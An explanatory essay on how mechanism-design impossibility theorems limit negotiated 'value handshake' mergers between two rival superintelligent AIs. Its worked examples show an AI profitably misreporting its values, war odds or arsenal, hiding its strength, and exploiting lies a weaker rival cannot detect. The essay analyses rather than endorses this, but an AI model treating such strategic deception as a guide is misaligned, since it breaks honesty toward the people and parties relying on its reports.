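# Mechanism-design impossibility theorems and the merging of rival AIs' objectives

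## What would it mean for two rival AIs to merge their objectives, and why might they lie?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for making joint decisions when each participant knows something the others do not. For example, a seller knows the lowest price she would accept, and a voter knows which candidate he prefers. The economist Leonid Hurwicz started the field in 1960 and shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for it with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. Several of its best-known results are impossibility theorems, which prove that no rules can combine certain attractive properties, because some participant would always have a reason to misreport what it knows.

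Two powerful AI systems with incompatible goals might avoid a war by handing control to a single successor that pursues a compromise between them. Such an agreement is called a merger, or value handshake. Its terms would depend on what each AI wants and how well it would do in a fight, and each AI knows these things about itself better than its rival does. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite, Hurwicz and Myerson–Satterthwaite theorems limit what any negotiation can achieve under those conditions.

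### The value handshake

In *The Hour I First Believed*, a speculative essay posted on April Fools' Day, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) imagines that humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, while aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is to make thumbtacks. The two could fight when they meet, but either might lose and be destroyed, and weapons use up matter that could have become paperclips. A weakened winner would be vulnerable to a third party, and a desperate loser might wreck the universe before it was destroyed. Since both AIs are superintelligent, they might also foresee who would win, which would make fighting unnecessary.

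Two rival AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks, could sign a treaty and take half the universe each. Alexander thinks a merger would serve them better. If some resources suit paperclips and others suit thumbtacks, a single successor can put each to its best use without trading, and it can deal with outsiders as one agent. Suppose the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war and the thumbtack AI has a 40% chance. If both "know and agree on these odds", they can rewrite themselves as one AI that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix.

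That "if" is doing a great deal of work, and the trouble starts there. But first the mix itself needs a definition.

### What the successor maximises

Let U_A be the utility function of the first AI, which assigns a number to every possible outcome according to how much that AI wants it, and let U_B be the same for the second. The simplest joint utility function for the successor is a weighted sum:

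W = αU_A + (1−α)U_B

The weight α is between 0 and 1, and the successor chooses whatever maximizes the expected value of W. In the paperclip story, α is 0.6.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic reason for merging objectives as a weighted sum in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). As Mongin (1994) states the theorem, it assumes that the individuals and the planner who decides for them all rank gambles by expected utility, as the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern theory of rational choice requires. It also assumes that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. It follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant. In a merger, the rival AIs are the individuals and their successor is the planner.

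*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows why the merged objective is a weighted sum, in an argument that carries over to two AIs. The argument gives each AI's worst outcome a utility of 0 and compares two gambles on a fair coin. In the first gamble, heads gives both AIs their part of some compromise and tails gives both their worst outcome. In the second, heads gives A its part and B its worst outcome, and tails does the reverse. Each AI has the same chance of getting its part in both gambles, so each is indifferent between them, and the successor must be indifferent too. The successor's value for the whole compromise therefore equals its value for A's part alone plus its value for B's part alone. Each of these values must rise in proportion to that AI's own utility, since the other AI has nothing at stake in it, so the total is a weighted sum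 of the two AIs' utilities.

The theorem does not pick α. Any weight strictly between 0 and 1 respects what both AIs want, including weights that one of them would go to war to avoid. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the unit of a utility scale is also arbitrary. Doubling every number in U_A while halving its weight produces the same successor. So a weight of 0.6 means nothing until the AIs agree on a scale, for instance by giving each AI's best outcome 100 points and its worst 0.

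The weight α sets how much each AI's utility counts in the merged objective, not what share of the universe each AI gets. Suppose that all matter suits paperclips and thumbtacks equally well, and that each AI's utility is the fraction of matter turned into its product. If α = 0.6 and x is the fraction turned into paperclips, then W = 0.6x + 0.4(1−x) = 0.4 + 0.2x. This is highest at x = 1, so the successor makes only paperclips. To get a 60-40 mix, the AIs need utility functions with diminishing returns, or a lottery.

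The comments on a LessWrong post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, contain a sharper case. (LessWrong is an online forum on rationality and AI, and CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for what a benevolent AI should aim at.) One agent cares only about whether at least 90% of the universe becomes paperclips, the other only about whether 90% becomes staples, and each has a 30% chance of getting its way by fighting. Any certain outcome leaves at least one of them with nothing, so that agent would rather fight. A fair coin toss gives each a 50% chance, which both prefer to war. Yet an agent that maximises a weighted sum of the two utilities never strictly prefers a coin toss to the better of its two outcomes. One commenter suggests tossing the coin first and then building the successor that the result calls for. Another agrees that this works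 but finds it unsatisfying, since the successor would not embody the pair's joint preferences.

### How a false report pays

An invented example shows what each AI can gain by misreporting. Two AIs, A and B, must divide three star clusters, and each has 100 points to spread across the clusters according to how much it values them. A's true chance of winning a war against B is 60%, so the successor multiplies A's points by 0.6 and B's by 0.4, then assigns each cluster to the goal with the higher weighted value.

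| Cluster | True value to A | True value to B | A's value × 0.6 | B's value × 0.4 | Serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 10 | 42 | 4 | A |
| Y | 20 | 40 | 12 | 16 | B |
| Z | 10 | 50 | 6 | 20 | B |

If both report honestly, A gets 70 points and B gets 90. Both would do far worse in a war. If the winner takes everything and each side loses the equivalent of 20 points by fighting, A expects 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 points from a war and B expects 20.

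If A falsely reports its values as 50, 40 and 10, cluster Y scores 24 for A and 16 for B, so it moves from B to A. A ends up with 90 points and B with 50. A can also report its values honestly but convince B that the odds in a war are 75-25 in A's favor. Y then scores 15 for A and 10 for B, and A again ends up with 90. Either lie gains A 20 points, and B has no reason to walk away because it still does much better than it would in a war.

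B is also tempted to lie. By reporting 0, 65 and 35, it can win back Y, 26 to 24, from an A that has exaggerated its values. These two lies cancel out and do little harm, but others may not, because A has to choose its lie without knowing what B wants. Suppose A expects B to fight hard for Y, and so overstates Z instead, reporting 45, 10 and 45. A then gets X and Z, worth 80 to it, and B gets Y, worth 40. Both are worse off than if A had received clusters X and Y, worth 90 to it, and B had received Z, worth 50.

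The cap of 100 points and B's option to refuse both limit how much A can take. Without the cap, A could multiply all its numbers by ten and take everything. Even with the cap, A could win all three clusters by reporting 20, 35 and 45, but B would then get nothing and would do better to refuse and fight.

### Would rational AIs ever fight?

Some contributors to LessWrong have argued that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war, because war destroys resources that both sides want. If two agents fight because each expects to win, at least one of them holds a false belief, and better reasoners would share their evidence and agree on a forecast. If they couldn't agree, they could commit to accepting the result of a less destructive test, such as a simulated war or a real one confined to 1% of the universe. In the strongest version of this view, the two AIs merge immediately, and an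 agent that predictably misses a deal in its own interest is not rational.

Other contributors reply that an AI bargaining over its share has a strong incentive to exaggerate its arsenal, and that a more capable AI would be better at faking the evidence.

The reply draws on *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when fighting is costly. His starting point favours the optimists. Suppose the disputed issue lies on a scale from 0 to 1, side A wins a war with probability p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, A expects p − c_A from war and B expects 1 − p − c_B. A peaceful bargain therefore always exists, because both prefer any division that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B. In Fearon's illustration, two players divide $100, and either can instead pay $20 to fight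 for the whole sum with a 50% chance of winning. War is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31.

The players may still fail to find a split that both prefer to war. If each is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of the $100 satisfies both. Following later work by Harsanyi, Fearon holds that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so their disagreement must come from private information. Private information alone does not explain a war, since the parties could share what they know. They don't because each has an incentive to misrepresent it. If A would demand less whenever B announced it was ready to fight, B would make the announcement however weak it was, and A would learn nothing from it. A costly signal such as mobilising troops can carry more information, because a bluffer is less willing to pay for it,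 but it can also make war more likely.

Rivals can also gain by hiding their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. Fearon argues that Japan could not reveal any of this to get a better settlement. An AI whose best weapon works only by surprise would be in a similar position.

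Fearon's second cause of war is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war collapses because one of them would later have an incentive to break it. Another LessWrong post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both causes to states racing to build superintelligence and puts more weight on commitment. Fearon also considers disputes over indivisible things, but finds this explanation less compelling, partly because the parties can hold a lottery instead. He notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

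So the optimists are right that a better deal than war exists, but this doesn't establish their claim that superintelligences would find some procedure for reaching it. Fearon's model cannot refute that claim by itself, because it assumes one procedure, in which one side makes a demand and the other accepts it or fights. A defender of instant merging can always answer that cleverer negotiators would use a different one. Settling the question requires results that hold for every procedure, which mechanism design was developed to provide.

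### The terms

A party's *type* is everything relevant that it knows about itself but the other party does not. In the example above, A's type consists of the values it places on the three clusters and what it privately knows about its own strength. θ_A and θ_B denote the true types.

A *mechanism* is any set of rules that turns the parties' messages into an outcome. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) traces this definition to Hurwicz, who described a game in which participants send messages to each other or to a central point, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. Haggling, sealed bids and a thousand years of exchanged simulations all fit the definition. In a merger, the outcome is a particular successor plus any payments between the parties. The *fallback* is what each party gets if they don't agree,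 which in the example is 40 points for A and 20 for B.

Truthfulness comes in two strengths. Suppose a mechanism asks each party to report its type, and let f be the rule that turns the reports into an outcome. The mechanism is *strategy-proof* if telling the truth is best for each party whatever the other says. For A this means that, for every true type θ_A, every lie r_A and every report r_B by the other side,

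U_A(f(θ_A, r_B)) ≥ U_A(f(r_A, r_B)),

where U_A is the utility function that goes with θ_A. A party in such a mechanism need not guess anything about its rival. The weaker condition, *Bayesian incentive-compatible*, requires only that truth be best on average for each party if the other tells the truth. The average runs over the types that the other party might have, so each side needs a probability for each of them. Every strategy-proof mechanism meets the weaker condition as well, but the reverse does not hold.

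An outcome is *ex post efficient* if, given the true types, no other outcome is better for one party and no worse for the other. This rules out waste but not unfairness. In the cluster example, 70 for A and 90 for B is efficient, and so is the 90 and 50 that results from a successful lie. The 80 and 40 that results from the bungled lie is inefficient, because both parties would do better with 90 and 50.

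*Budget balance* means that payments between the parties sum to zero, so no outsider subsidises the deal. The condition matters because a rich enough outsider could pay both sides to be honest, but two AIs that control everything within reach may have no such outsider.

*Voluntary participation* means that each party expects at least its fallback payoff, and it matters a lot when the party judges this. Suppose B is equally likely to be strong, with a fallback of 50, or weak, with a fallback of 20. A proposed merger gives it 40 either way. Before B knows its type, its expected fallback is 35, so it accepts, and the merger satisfies participation *ex ante*. If B then learns that it is strong, it refuses, so the merger fails the *interim* test, which applies when a party knows its own type but not the other's.

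The *ex post* test applies once all types are known, and it is even stricter. Suppose B has a fallback worth 40, and a merger would give it 60 if A is weak and 30 if A is strong, with even chances. B expects 45, so it signs at the interim stage, but if A turns out to be strong, B would have been better off with its fallback.

### Why theorems about honesty cover every negotiation

To illustrate private information, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences uses the example of Erika, who owns a piano, and Peter, who might buy it. Neither knows what the piano is worth to the other. Erika could name a final price, or Peter could, or both could write down a price and trade halfway between the two if his is higher. Under each procedure, they sometimes fail to trade even though Peter values the piano more than Erika does. Another procedure might do better, but nobody could check every possible one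 individually.

The *revelation principle* removes the need to. It works as follows.

1. Take any negotiation, however elaborate, and suppose that each AI follows the strategy that serves it best given the strategy of the other. A strategy is a recipe that tells an AI what to say for each type it might have. Perhaps the recipe for an A with a true 60% chance of winning a war is to claim 75%.
2. Imagine an arbiter who holds both recipes. Each AI sends the arbiter a single message, stating its type.
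3. The arbiter plays out the original negotiation on the AIs' behalf. Told "60%", the arbiter enters A's usual claim of 75%, does the same for B, and puts the result into effect.
4. Ask whether A could gain by telling the arbiter "65%". The arbiter would then enter whatever an A with a 65% chance would have claimed. But A was free to make that claim in the original negotiation, and 75% served it at least as well. A has nothing to gain from lying to an arbiter who already does the exaggerating for it.

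The arbiter's procedure is a mechanism in which both AIs tell the truth, and it produces the same outcomes and payoffs as the original negotiation. So if some negotiation achieves an efficient merger, a truthful mechanism achieves it too. A proof that no truthful mechanism can achieve something is therefore also a proof that no negotiation can.

The arbiter is only a device for the proof, so nobody has to build one, and the proof doesn't imply that real negotiators would be honest. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the philosopher Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, extended it to the case where each party reasons about averages. The Academy also cautions that one mechanism can have several equilibria, some much worse than others. This limits the principle's use in designing good institutions, but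 it doesn't weaken an impossibility theorem, which rules out even the best equilibrium. The assumption in step 4 that A can send any message, true or false, matters more for AIs, because it would not hold for an AI that could prove facts about itself.

### What the three theorems forbid

Economists proved these theorems about voting and trade. The last column of the table applies them to mergers by analogy and is not part of the theorems.

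| Theorem | Assumes | Forbids | Read as a claim about mergers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbard–Satterthwaite | At least three outcomes are attainable, any ranking of them could be a party's true one, and the mechanism uses no lotteries | A strategy-proof mechanism without a dictator, meaning a party that always gets its favourite attainable outcome | If honesty is always best for both AIs, one of them alone chooses the successor |
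| Hurwicz | The parties own divisible goods and can exchange them, and their preferences may vary widely | A mechanism that is strategy-proof, ex post efficient and never leaves a party below its fallback | If either AI may refuse, honesty whatever the other says comes at the price of waste |
| Myerson–Satterthwaite | A buyer and a seller bargain over one item, their private values are independent with overlapping ranges, and money counts equally for both | A mechanism that is Bayesian incentive-compatible, ex post efficient, budget-balanced and voluntary at the interim stage | Even if honesty need only be best on average, some mergers that would benefit both AIs fail unless an outsider pays |

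## What does the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rule out?

A strategy-proof rule would suit a merger well because no AI could gain by lying about its objectives. Allan Gibbard, in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and Mark Satterthwaite, in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions* (1975), independently proved that very few rules are strategy-proof.

### The theorem

Take any rule that asks each party to rank the options and then selects one of them without using chance. If a party's true ranking could be any ranking at all, then at least one of the following holds:

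- In some situation, a party can get an option it prefers by misreporting its ranking.
- One party is a dictator, who always gets its favourite among the options that the rule can select.
- The rule can select at most two options.

The revelation principle implies that replacing the ballots with bargaining does not avoid the impossibility. Gibbard derived the theorem from a more general one about game forms, which are the rules of a game without payoffs.

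The theorem does not apply to rules with only two options, because a party can lie only about which option it prefers. For example, "keep the default unless both parties prefer the alternative" is strategy-proof and has no dictator. A party that wants the alternative can only hurt itself by saying it prefers the default.

In a merger, the options are joint policies, meaning complete plans for what the successor would do. The three star clusters in the earlier example allow eight joint policies, since each cluster can serve either goal. Two AIs dividing a galaxy would have far more, so the exception for two options is of little use to them.

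The theorem has no condition about voluntary participation, so it applies even to parties that must accept whatever the rule selects. If the AIs can refuse, dictatorship is usually ruled out too, because the other AI would reject it. In the cluster example, a dictatorial A would take all three clusters, and B would rather fight.

### A proof for two parties

*Another direct proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem* (Sen, 2001) gives a short argument for two parties, roughly as follows. Suppose a rule is strategy-proof and can select at least three options, including a, b and c. Options that the rule can never select don't affect the argument.

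1. *If both AIs rank an option first, the rule selects it.* Some pair of reports leads to a. Change A's report to one that has a on top. The outcome must still be a, since otherwise an A that truly ranked a first would send the old report instead. Now change B's report in the same way, and the outcome is still a.

2. *The rule always selects somebody's favourite.* Suppose A's favourite is a and B's is b, but the rule selects c. Let B send a new report that ranks b first and a second. The outcome can't be b, because B would then have lied in the original situation to get b instead of c. It can't be any third option either, because a B with the new ranking could claim a as its favourite and get it by step 1. So the outcome is a. By the same argument with the roles swapped, if only A changes its report, to a first and b second, the outcome is b. Now let both send their new reports. A could get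 a by returning to its old report, so a strategy-proof rule must select a. B could get b by returning to its old report, so the rule must also select b. It can't select both, so it never selected c in the first place.

3. *The favourite always belongs to the same AI.* Suppose that A's favourite is a, B's is b, and the rule selects a for one such pair of reports. It must then select a for every pair with these favourites, or one of the AIs could gain by switching reports. Now let A rank c first and a second. By step 2 the outcome is c or b. If it were b, A would claim a as its favourite and get a, so the outcome is c. Next, let B put some other option d on top. The outcome is c or d. If it were d, a B that ranked b first and d second would make the same report falsely, to get d instead of c. So A still gets c. Repeating these moves covers every pair of favourites, and A is a dictator. If the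 rule had selected b at the start, B would be the dictator.

### A coin flip for total control

A lottery can at least divide the dictator's power among the parties. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied schemes in which the parties' rankings determine a probability for each option instead of a single winner. One strategy-proof scheme picks a ballot at random and selects its top option. Another picks two options at random and uses the ballots to decide between them. Gibbard calls both schemes unattractive but proves that no strategy-proof scheme is much better, because every such scheme is a random mixture of rules that depend on only one party's ranking and rules that can select only from a fixed pair of options.

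A mild efficiency condition narrows this further. It requires that a scheme never select an option when there is another that everyone prefers. With three or more options, this excludes every rule with a fixed pair, because everyone might prefer a third option to both. Only random dictatorships remain, in which each party has a fixed probability of being the dictator.

Gibbard's voters only rank the options, but an AI could also report how strongly it prefers one to another. Aanund Hylland's unpublished *Strategy proofness of voting procedures with lotteries as outcomes and infinite sets of strategies* (1980) showed that this extra information does not help. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof and the exact conditions. If there are at least three options, and each party has a single favourite but may otherwise have any utility function,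 then a scheme that is certain to select any option everyone ranks first is strategy-proof if and only if it is a random dictatorship.

For two AIs, a random dictatorship is a coin flip for total control of the successor. The coin may be biased, but the bias cannot depend on what the AIs report. If both already agree that A would win a war 60% of the time, they could give A a 60% chance of control. In the cluster example, A would then expect 60 points and B 40. Both would accept because they would do worse in a war, but a merger based on honest reports would have given A 70 points and B 90.

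Random dictatorships generally pass over compromises. Dutta and colleagues describe 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but share the same second choice, which a random dictatorship never selects. Suppose two AIs, A and B, face a lottery in which A takes control with probability β and B otherwise. If each AI values its own favourite at 1 and its rival's at 0, both prefer a compromise to the lottery whenever it is worth more than β to A and more than 1−β to B. For this reason, Gibbard and Hylland both find that under a stricter efficiency condition, which requires that no other lottery be better for everyone, a strategy-proof scheme has to be an outright dictatorship.

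The theorems about lotteries leave two small exceptions. The first is when a party is indifferent between several favourites. Gibbard describes a serial dictatorship, in which a "prime henchman" chooses among the dictator's favourites. If A wanted only one galaxy's worth of paperclips and did not care what happened elsewhere, B could have everything else, and neither would have a reason to lie. The second is when utilities are coarse, meaning that a party's utilities for any two options are either equal or differ by at least some minimum amount. For such parties, Dutta and colleagues construct a strategy-proof scheme that is not a random dictatorship. But as the minimum shrinks towards zero, all such schemes approach random dictatorships wherever they converge. An AI that can distinguish very similar futures would therefore gain little from the second exception.

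### A lie about a compromise

Suppose there are three candidate successors, one that serves only A, one that serves only B, and a compromise. Each AI values its own successor at 1 and its rival's at 0. The compromise is worth x to A and y to B, and each AI knows only its own value. The rule selects the compromise if the reported x and y add up to more than 1. Otherwise it chooses between the other two successors by a fair coin flip, which gives the AIs an expected total value of 1.

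Let x = 0.4 and y = 0.7. If both AIs are honest, the compromise wins with a total of 1.1, and A gets 0.4. If A claims the compromise is worth only 0.2 to it, the reports add up to 0.9, so the rule flips the coin and A expects 0.5. A gains 0.1 from the lie, B loses 0.2, and the total falls to 1.

A can find this lie without knowing anything about B. If x is below 0.5, A prefers the coin and does best to report 0. If x is above 0.5, it prefers the compromise and does best to report 1. If B does the same, they get the compromise only when both value it above 0.5, so in practice either AI can veto it.

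A rule that gave them these vetoes openly would be strategy-proof and have no dictator. This doesn't contradict the theorems above, because they assume that an AI's favourite could be anything, whereas here each AI already knows the other's. But the veto rule is inefficient. With x = 0.4 and y = 0.7, it flips the coin and each AI expects 0.5. A lottery with a 5/6 chance of the compromise and a 1/6 chance of A's favourite would also give A 0.5, but would give B about 0.58. Postl (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Compromises*, proved that only dictatorial rules are both strategy-proof and ex post efficient in this setting. He notes that this does not follow from any earlier theorem.

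### Honesty on average

Strategy-proofness may be too strong a requirement. Börgers and Postl (2009), in *Efficient compromising*, study the same three options under the weaker Bayesian standard. In their model, x and y are drawn independently from a single distribution between 0 and 1 that both parties know. There are no payments and no right to refuse.

They prove that no mechanism can always select the option with the highest weighted sum of utilities if the weights give both parties some say. A successor with a joint utility function should always select that option. This is a stronger requirement than ex post efficiency, which even a dictatorship satisfies.

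The reason is easiest to see when the weights are unequal. If α = 0.6, A's favourite scores 0.6, B's favourite scores 0.4 and the compromise scores 0.6x + 0.4y. B's favourite can never win, so the best outcome B can get is the compromise, and B will claim that y = 1 whatever its true value.

With equal weights, the mechanism can require each AI to give up some chance of its own favourite in exchange for a better chance of the compromise. To set the terms of this trade correctly, it could give A its favourite with probability 1−y and B its favourite with probability 1−x whenever the reports add up to less than 1. A then prefers the compromise, worth x, to a 1−y chance of its favourite exactly when x + y is more than 1, so it has no reason to lie, and neither does B.

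If x = 0.2 and y = 0.3, A should get its favourite with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.8, a total of 1.5. Börgers and Postl show that every honest mechanism that selects the compromise in the right cases would have to give the same probabilities on average. Since these sum to more than 1, no such mechanism exists.

The loss is small, however. Börgers and Postl computed the best honest mechanism for the case where x and y are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. It falls short of the ideal total by about 0.015%, mainly because it rejects the compromise when one party values it at less than about 0.08, however much the other likes it. They repeated the calculation for 100 distributions, and the loss was always below 0.025%.

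They also compare this with a closely related problem in which each party may insist on a default, which here is equivalent to the coin flip. The best mechanism then selects the compromise only if x + y is above 1.25, and the loss rises to 2.23%. The table compares these results with the totals for the veto rule and the plain coin flip, calculated under the same assumption about x and y. The last column shows what share of the possible gain over a coin flip each rule achieves.

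| Rule | Kind of honesty | Average total | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always select the highest total | None, since both must reveal the truth unprompted | 1.167 | 100% |
| Best mechanism without a right to refuse | Best on average | 1.1665 | 99.9% |
| Best mechanism if either may insist on the coin | Best on average | 1.141 | 84% |
| Compromise only if both prefer it to the coin | Strategy-proof | 1.125 | 75% |
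| Coin flip for total control | Strategy-proof | 1.000 | 0% |

In this model, private information about the compromise does very little harm by itself. Most of the loss comes from the right to refuse and from requiring honesty whatever the other party says. The 0.015% figure is not a reliable estimate for a real merger, though, because the model has only one compromise and assumes that both parties know the distribution of x and y and each other's rankings. Two AIs of alien design might not agree on any distribution. But a merger would involve many compromises, and bundling them might reduce the loss.

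### Limiting what the AIs could want

The original theorem assumes that any ranking of the options could be a party's true one. This seems too strong for AIs that know something about each other, but the proof uses only a small part of the assumption. Sen points out that it is enough if, for any two options, some possible ranking puts one first and the other second. The order of the options below them doesn't matter, so the theorem still applies if strange rankings of the less popular options are excluded.

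The theorem does not apply to the cluster example, because a policy that gives everything to B would never be A's first choice. This leaves room for rules such as letting A choose between cluster X alone and clusters Y and Z together, while B takes whatever remains. A has no reason to lie, and B has nothing to report. With the original values, A chooses X, and the result happens to be the same 70 and 90 as in the honest merger. But if A valued X, Y and Z at 45, 50 and 5, and B valued them at 10, 40 and 50, A would choose Y and Z for 55 points and leave B with 10. Both would prefer to give X and Y to A, for 95 points, and Z to B, for 50.

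Economists usually avoid the impossibility by assuming *single-peaked* preferences. The options lie along a line, and each party has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose two AIs must decide what share of the successor's resources to spend on defence against outsiders. They could fix a reference point of 20% and choose the median of that and their two reports. If A wants 25% and B wants 30%, the result is 25%. If A wants 10% and B wants 30%, the result is 20%, and A can't lower it by claiming to want 0%. This rule is strategy-proof and efficient, and neither AI is a dictator.

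This rule doesn't solve the main dispute, however. If the AIs use it to divide a uniform pile of matter, A wants 100% for its own goal and B wants A to have 0%, so the middle value is always the reference point. The AIs have no reason to lie about their favourite splits, but they still have to agree on the reference point, and that depends on how strong each of them is.

Single-peaked preferences also stop preventing random dictatorship when the options vary in more than one respect. Dutta and colleagues cite their earlier result that random dictatorship is again the only rule left when the options fill a region of two or more dimensions, even if each party has a single favourite and its preferences satisfy the usual conditions of smoothness and taste for averages. An AI could therefore settle single questions such as the defence budget honestly, but not a package of them at once, unless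 its preferences are simpler than these.

### Paying for honesty

Money offers a better way around the theorem. Suppose both AIs also value some resource, such as energy, at the same constant rate, so that handing over a fixed amount lowers either one's utility by 0.1 units. A *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* mechanism charges each party for the harm its report does to the other.

In the three-option example, the coin flip is the starting point. With x = 0.4 and y = 0.7, A loses 0.1 by moving from the coin flip to the compromise and B gains 0.2, so the mechanism selects the compromise. B's report caused the change, so B pays the 0.1 that A lost. If A instead claims that the compromise is worth only 0.2 to it, its apparent loss is 0.3 and the mechanism keeps the coin flip. But A's report has then deprived B of a gain of 0.2, so A pays 0.2 and ends up with 0.3, less than the 0.4 it would have had by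 reporting honestly.

B's payment can't go to A. If it did, A could report x = 0.31 instead of 0.4, raise its apparent loss to 0.19 and collect 0.19 from B. So the AIs must destroy the payment or give it to an outsider, and the mechanism fails budget balance. As Börgers and Postl note, the economists d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showed that, under the weaker Bayesian standard, payments can balance the budget and support efficient decisions if nobody may refuse to take part. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem deals with trade when the parties may refuse.

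It is not clear what two AIs that want to control everything could use as money. Energy and matter are part of what they are dividing, and each unit that A gives up is one less for making paperclips. If each AI values extra resources less as it gets more, or values them differently depending on which successor they build, the calculation above no longer works. The parties in Börgers and Postl's model can use the probability of their favourite option as a sort of money, but they can't give up more of it than they have.

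### Making lies hard to find

Computer scientists have suggested another way to live with the theorem: although every reasonable voting rule allows profitable lies, some rules may make those lies too hard to compute. Researchers in computational social choice, the field of the survey *Barriers to manipulation in voting*, have found voting rules for which finding a successful lie is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

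Superintelligence would not necessarily make such problems easy. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as the number of options or voters grows, and many individual cases may still be easy. An AI also doesn't have to find the best possible lie, only one that gets it a better outcome than the truth. In the three-option example, A only has to check whether x is below 0.5. If there are too many joint policies for A to search, the best one may also be hard for the mechanism to find.

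Hardness could even be harmful, because it would not protect both sides equally. If A is the better reasoner, it may find lies that B can't, while B reports its values honestly because it can't find a better option. In the cluster example, B loses 40 of its 90 points this way.

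## What does Hurwicz's theorem add when either AI may refuse?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not cover the simplest dispute between two AIs, which is how to divide resources that both want. The theorem assumes that a party's favourite could be any outcome, but in this dispute each AI's favourite is always to get everything. Hurwicz dealt with this kind of dispute in *On Informationally Decentralized Systems* (1972). He proved that when two people each own some amount of two divisible goods and can trade, no mechanism is strategy-proof, ex post efficient and ex post voluntary, where each person's fallback is to keep what they own. According to Serizawa's *Inefficiency of strategy-proof rules for pure exchange economies* (2002), the theorem applies if the parties could have any preferences from a sufficiently wide class.

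Any two of the three properties are easy to combine. If both parties keep what they own, nobody can gain by lying and nobody is worse off, but they miss every profitable trade. A dictatorship is strategy-proof and efficient, but the other party would refuse it. A market is voluntary and efficient if everyone is honest, but a party can gain by lying.

The theorem applies to mergers only by analogy. Suppose A controls a region rich in energy, B controls a region rich in metals, and each could use both resources. A merger is then in effect a trade, because the successor spends some of A's energy on B's goal and some of B's metals on A's. If either AI refuses, they stay separate and each keeps what it has. Both AIs know who owns what, and only the values they place on the goods are private. An AI that could also hide part of its holdings would have more ways to lie.

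### How the right to refuse rewards a lie

*Impossibility Results for Parametrized Notions of Efficiency and Strategy-proofness in Exchange Economies* (Cho, 2013) gives a short proof for parties whose utility rises in proportion to the amount of each good. The version below follows that proof with invented numbers. A owns one unit of good x, and B owns one unit of good y. A values a unit of x at 1 and a unit of y at 10, while B values a unit of x at 10 and a unit of y at 1. Suppose a mechanism has all three properties.

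1. *Find the efficient divisions.* If A still has some x and B still has some y, they can swap a little of each and both gain. So a division is efficient only if A has given up all its x or B has given up all its y.

2. *Remove the divisions that one of them would refuse.* Each AI's fallback is worth 1 to it. At one end of the remaining range, A gives up all its x for a tenth of B's y, which leaves A with 1 and B with 10.9. In the middle they swap everything and get 10 each. At the other end, A receives all of y and keeps nine-tenths of x, which leaves A with 10.9 and B with 1.

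3. *Pick any division in this range.* At least one of the AIs gets 10 or less. Suppose it is A.

4. *Let A lie.* A claims to value x at 5 and y at 1, so that it seems fond of what it already owns. B still appears to want x more than A does, since B would give up to ten units of y for one of x and A claims it would accept five. The efficient divisions are therefore the same as before. But A's fallback now appears to be worth 5, and all of y is worth only 1 to an AI with these values. The mechanism has to give A all of y and also let it keep at least 0.8 of x, or it would break its promise that nobody does worse than the fallback. It can't let A keep more than 0.9, because B would refuse.

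5. *Compare.* By its true values, A now gets between 10.8 and 10.9, which is more than the 10 or less that it got by telling the truth. B drops from at least 10 to somewhere between 1 and 2. If B had been the one with 10 or less in step 3, it could have told the mirror image of this lie.

The lie works because A has a right to refuse. The mechanism must give A at least as good an outcome as the fallback it reports, so A can narrow the acceptable divisions to those that suit it.

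The proof doesn't use payments, so the result holds whether or not the AIs have anything to use as money. It doesn't use probabilities either, because one case in which an AI gains by lying is enough to rule a mechanism out. The result therefore holds even if the AIs have no shared estimate of what each is likely to want. But A has to know a good deal about B to choose this particular lie safely. If B valued x at only 4, the same claim would make a trade look pointless, and A would be left with its fallback. The theorem therefore leaves open whether honesty could be best on average.

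### An example with market prices

Suppose again that A owns one unit of x and B one unit of y, but that each AI needs both goods. Each AI's true utility is √(xy), where x and y are the amounts it ends up with. The successor asks each AI for its values and divides the goods as a market would, at the price that makes reported demand equal supply. If both are honest, the price is one unit of x per unit of y, and each AI ends up with half a unit of each good and a utility of 0.5.

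An AI can lie about the weight w in its utility function, which is x to the power w times y to the power 1−w. The honest weight is 0.5. An AI with this utility function spends the fraction w of its wealth on x whatever the price. A's wealth is its unit of x, so if A claims a weight of 0.8, it keeps 0.8 of x and offers 0.2 for sale. B honestly spends half its wealth on x, so it gives up half of y. A therefore gets 0.5 of y for 0.2 of x, so the price of x is two and a half times what it would be if both were honest.

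| A's claimed weight on x | B's claimed weight on y | A receives (x, y) | A's true utility | B's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.63 | 0.32 |
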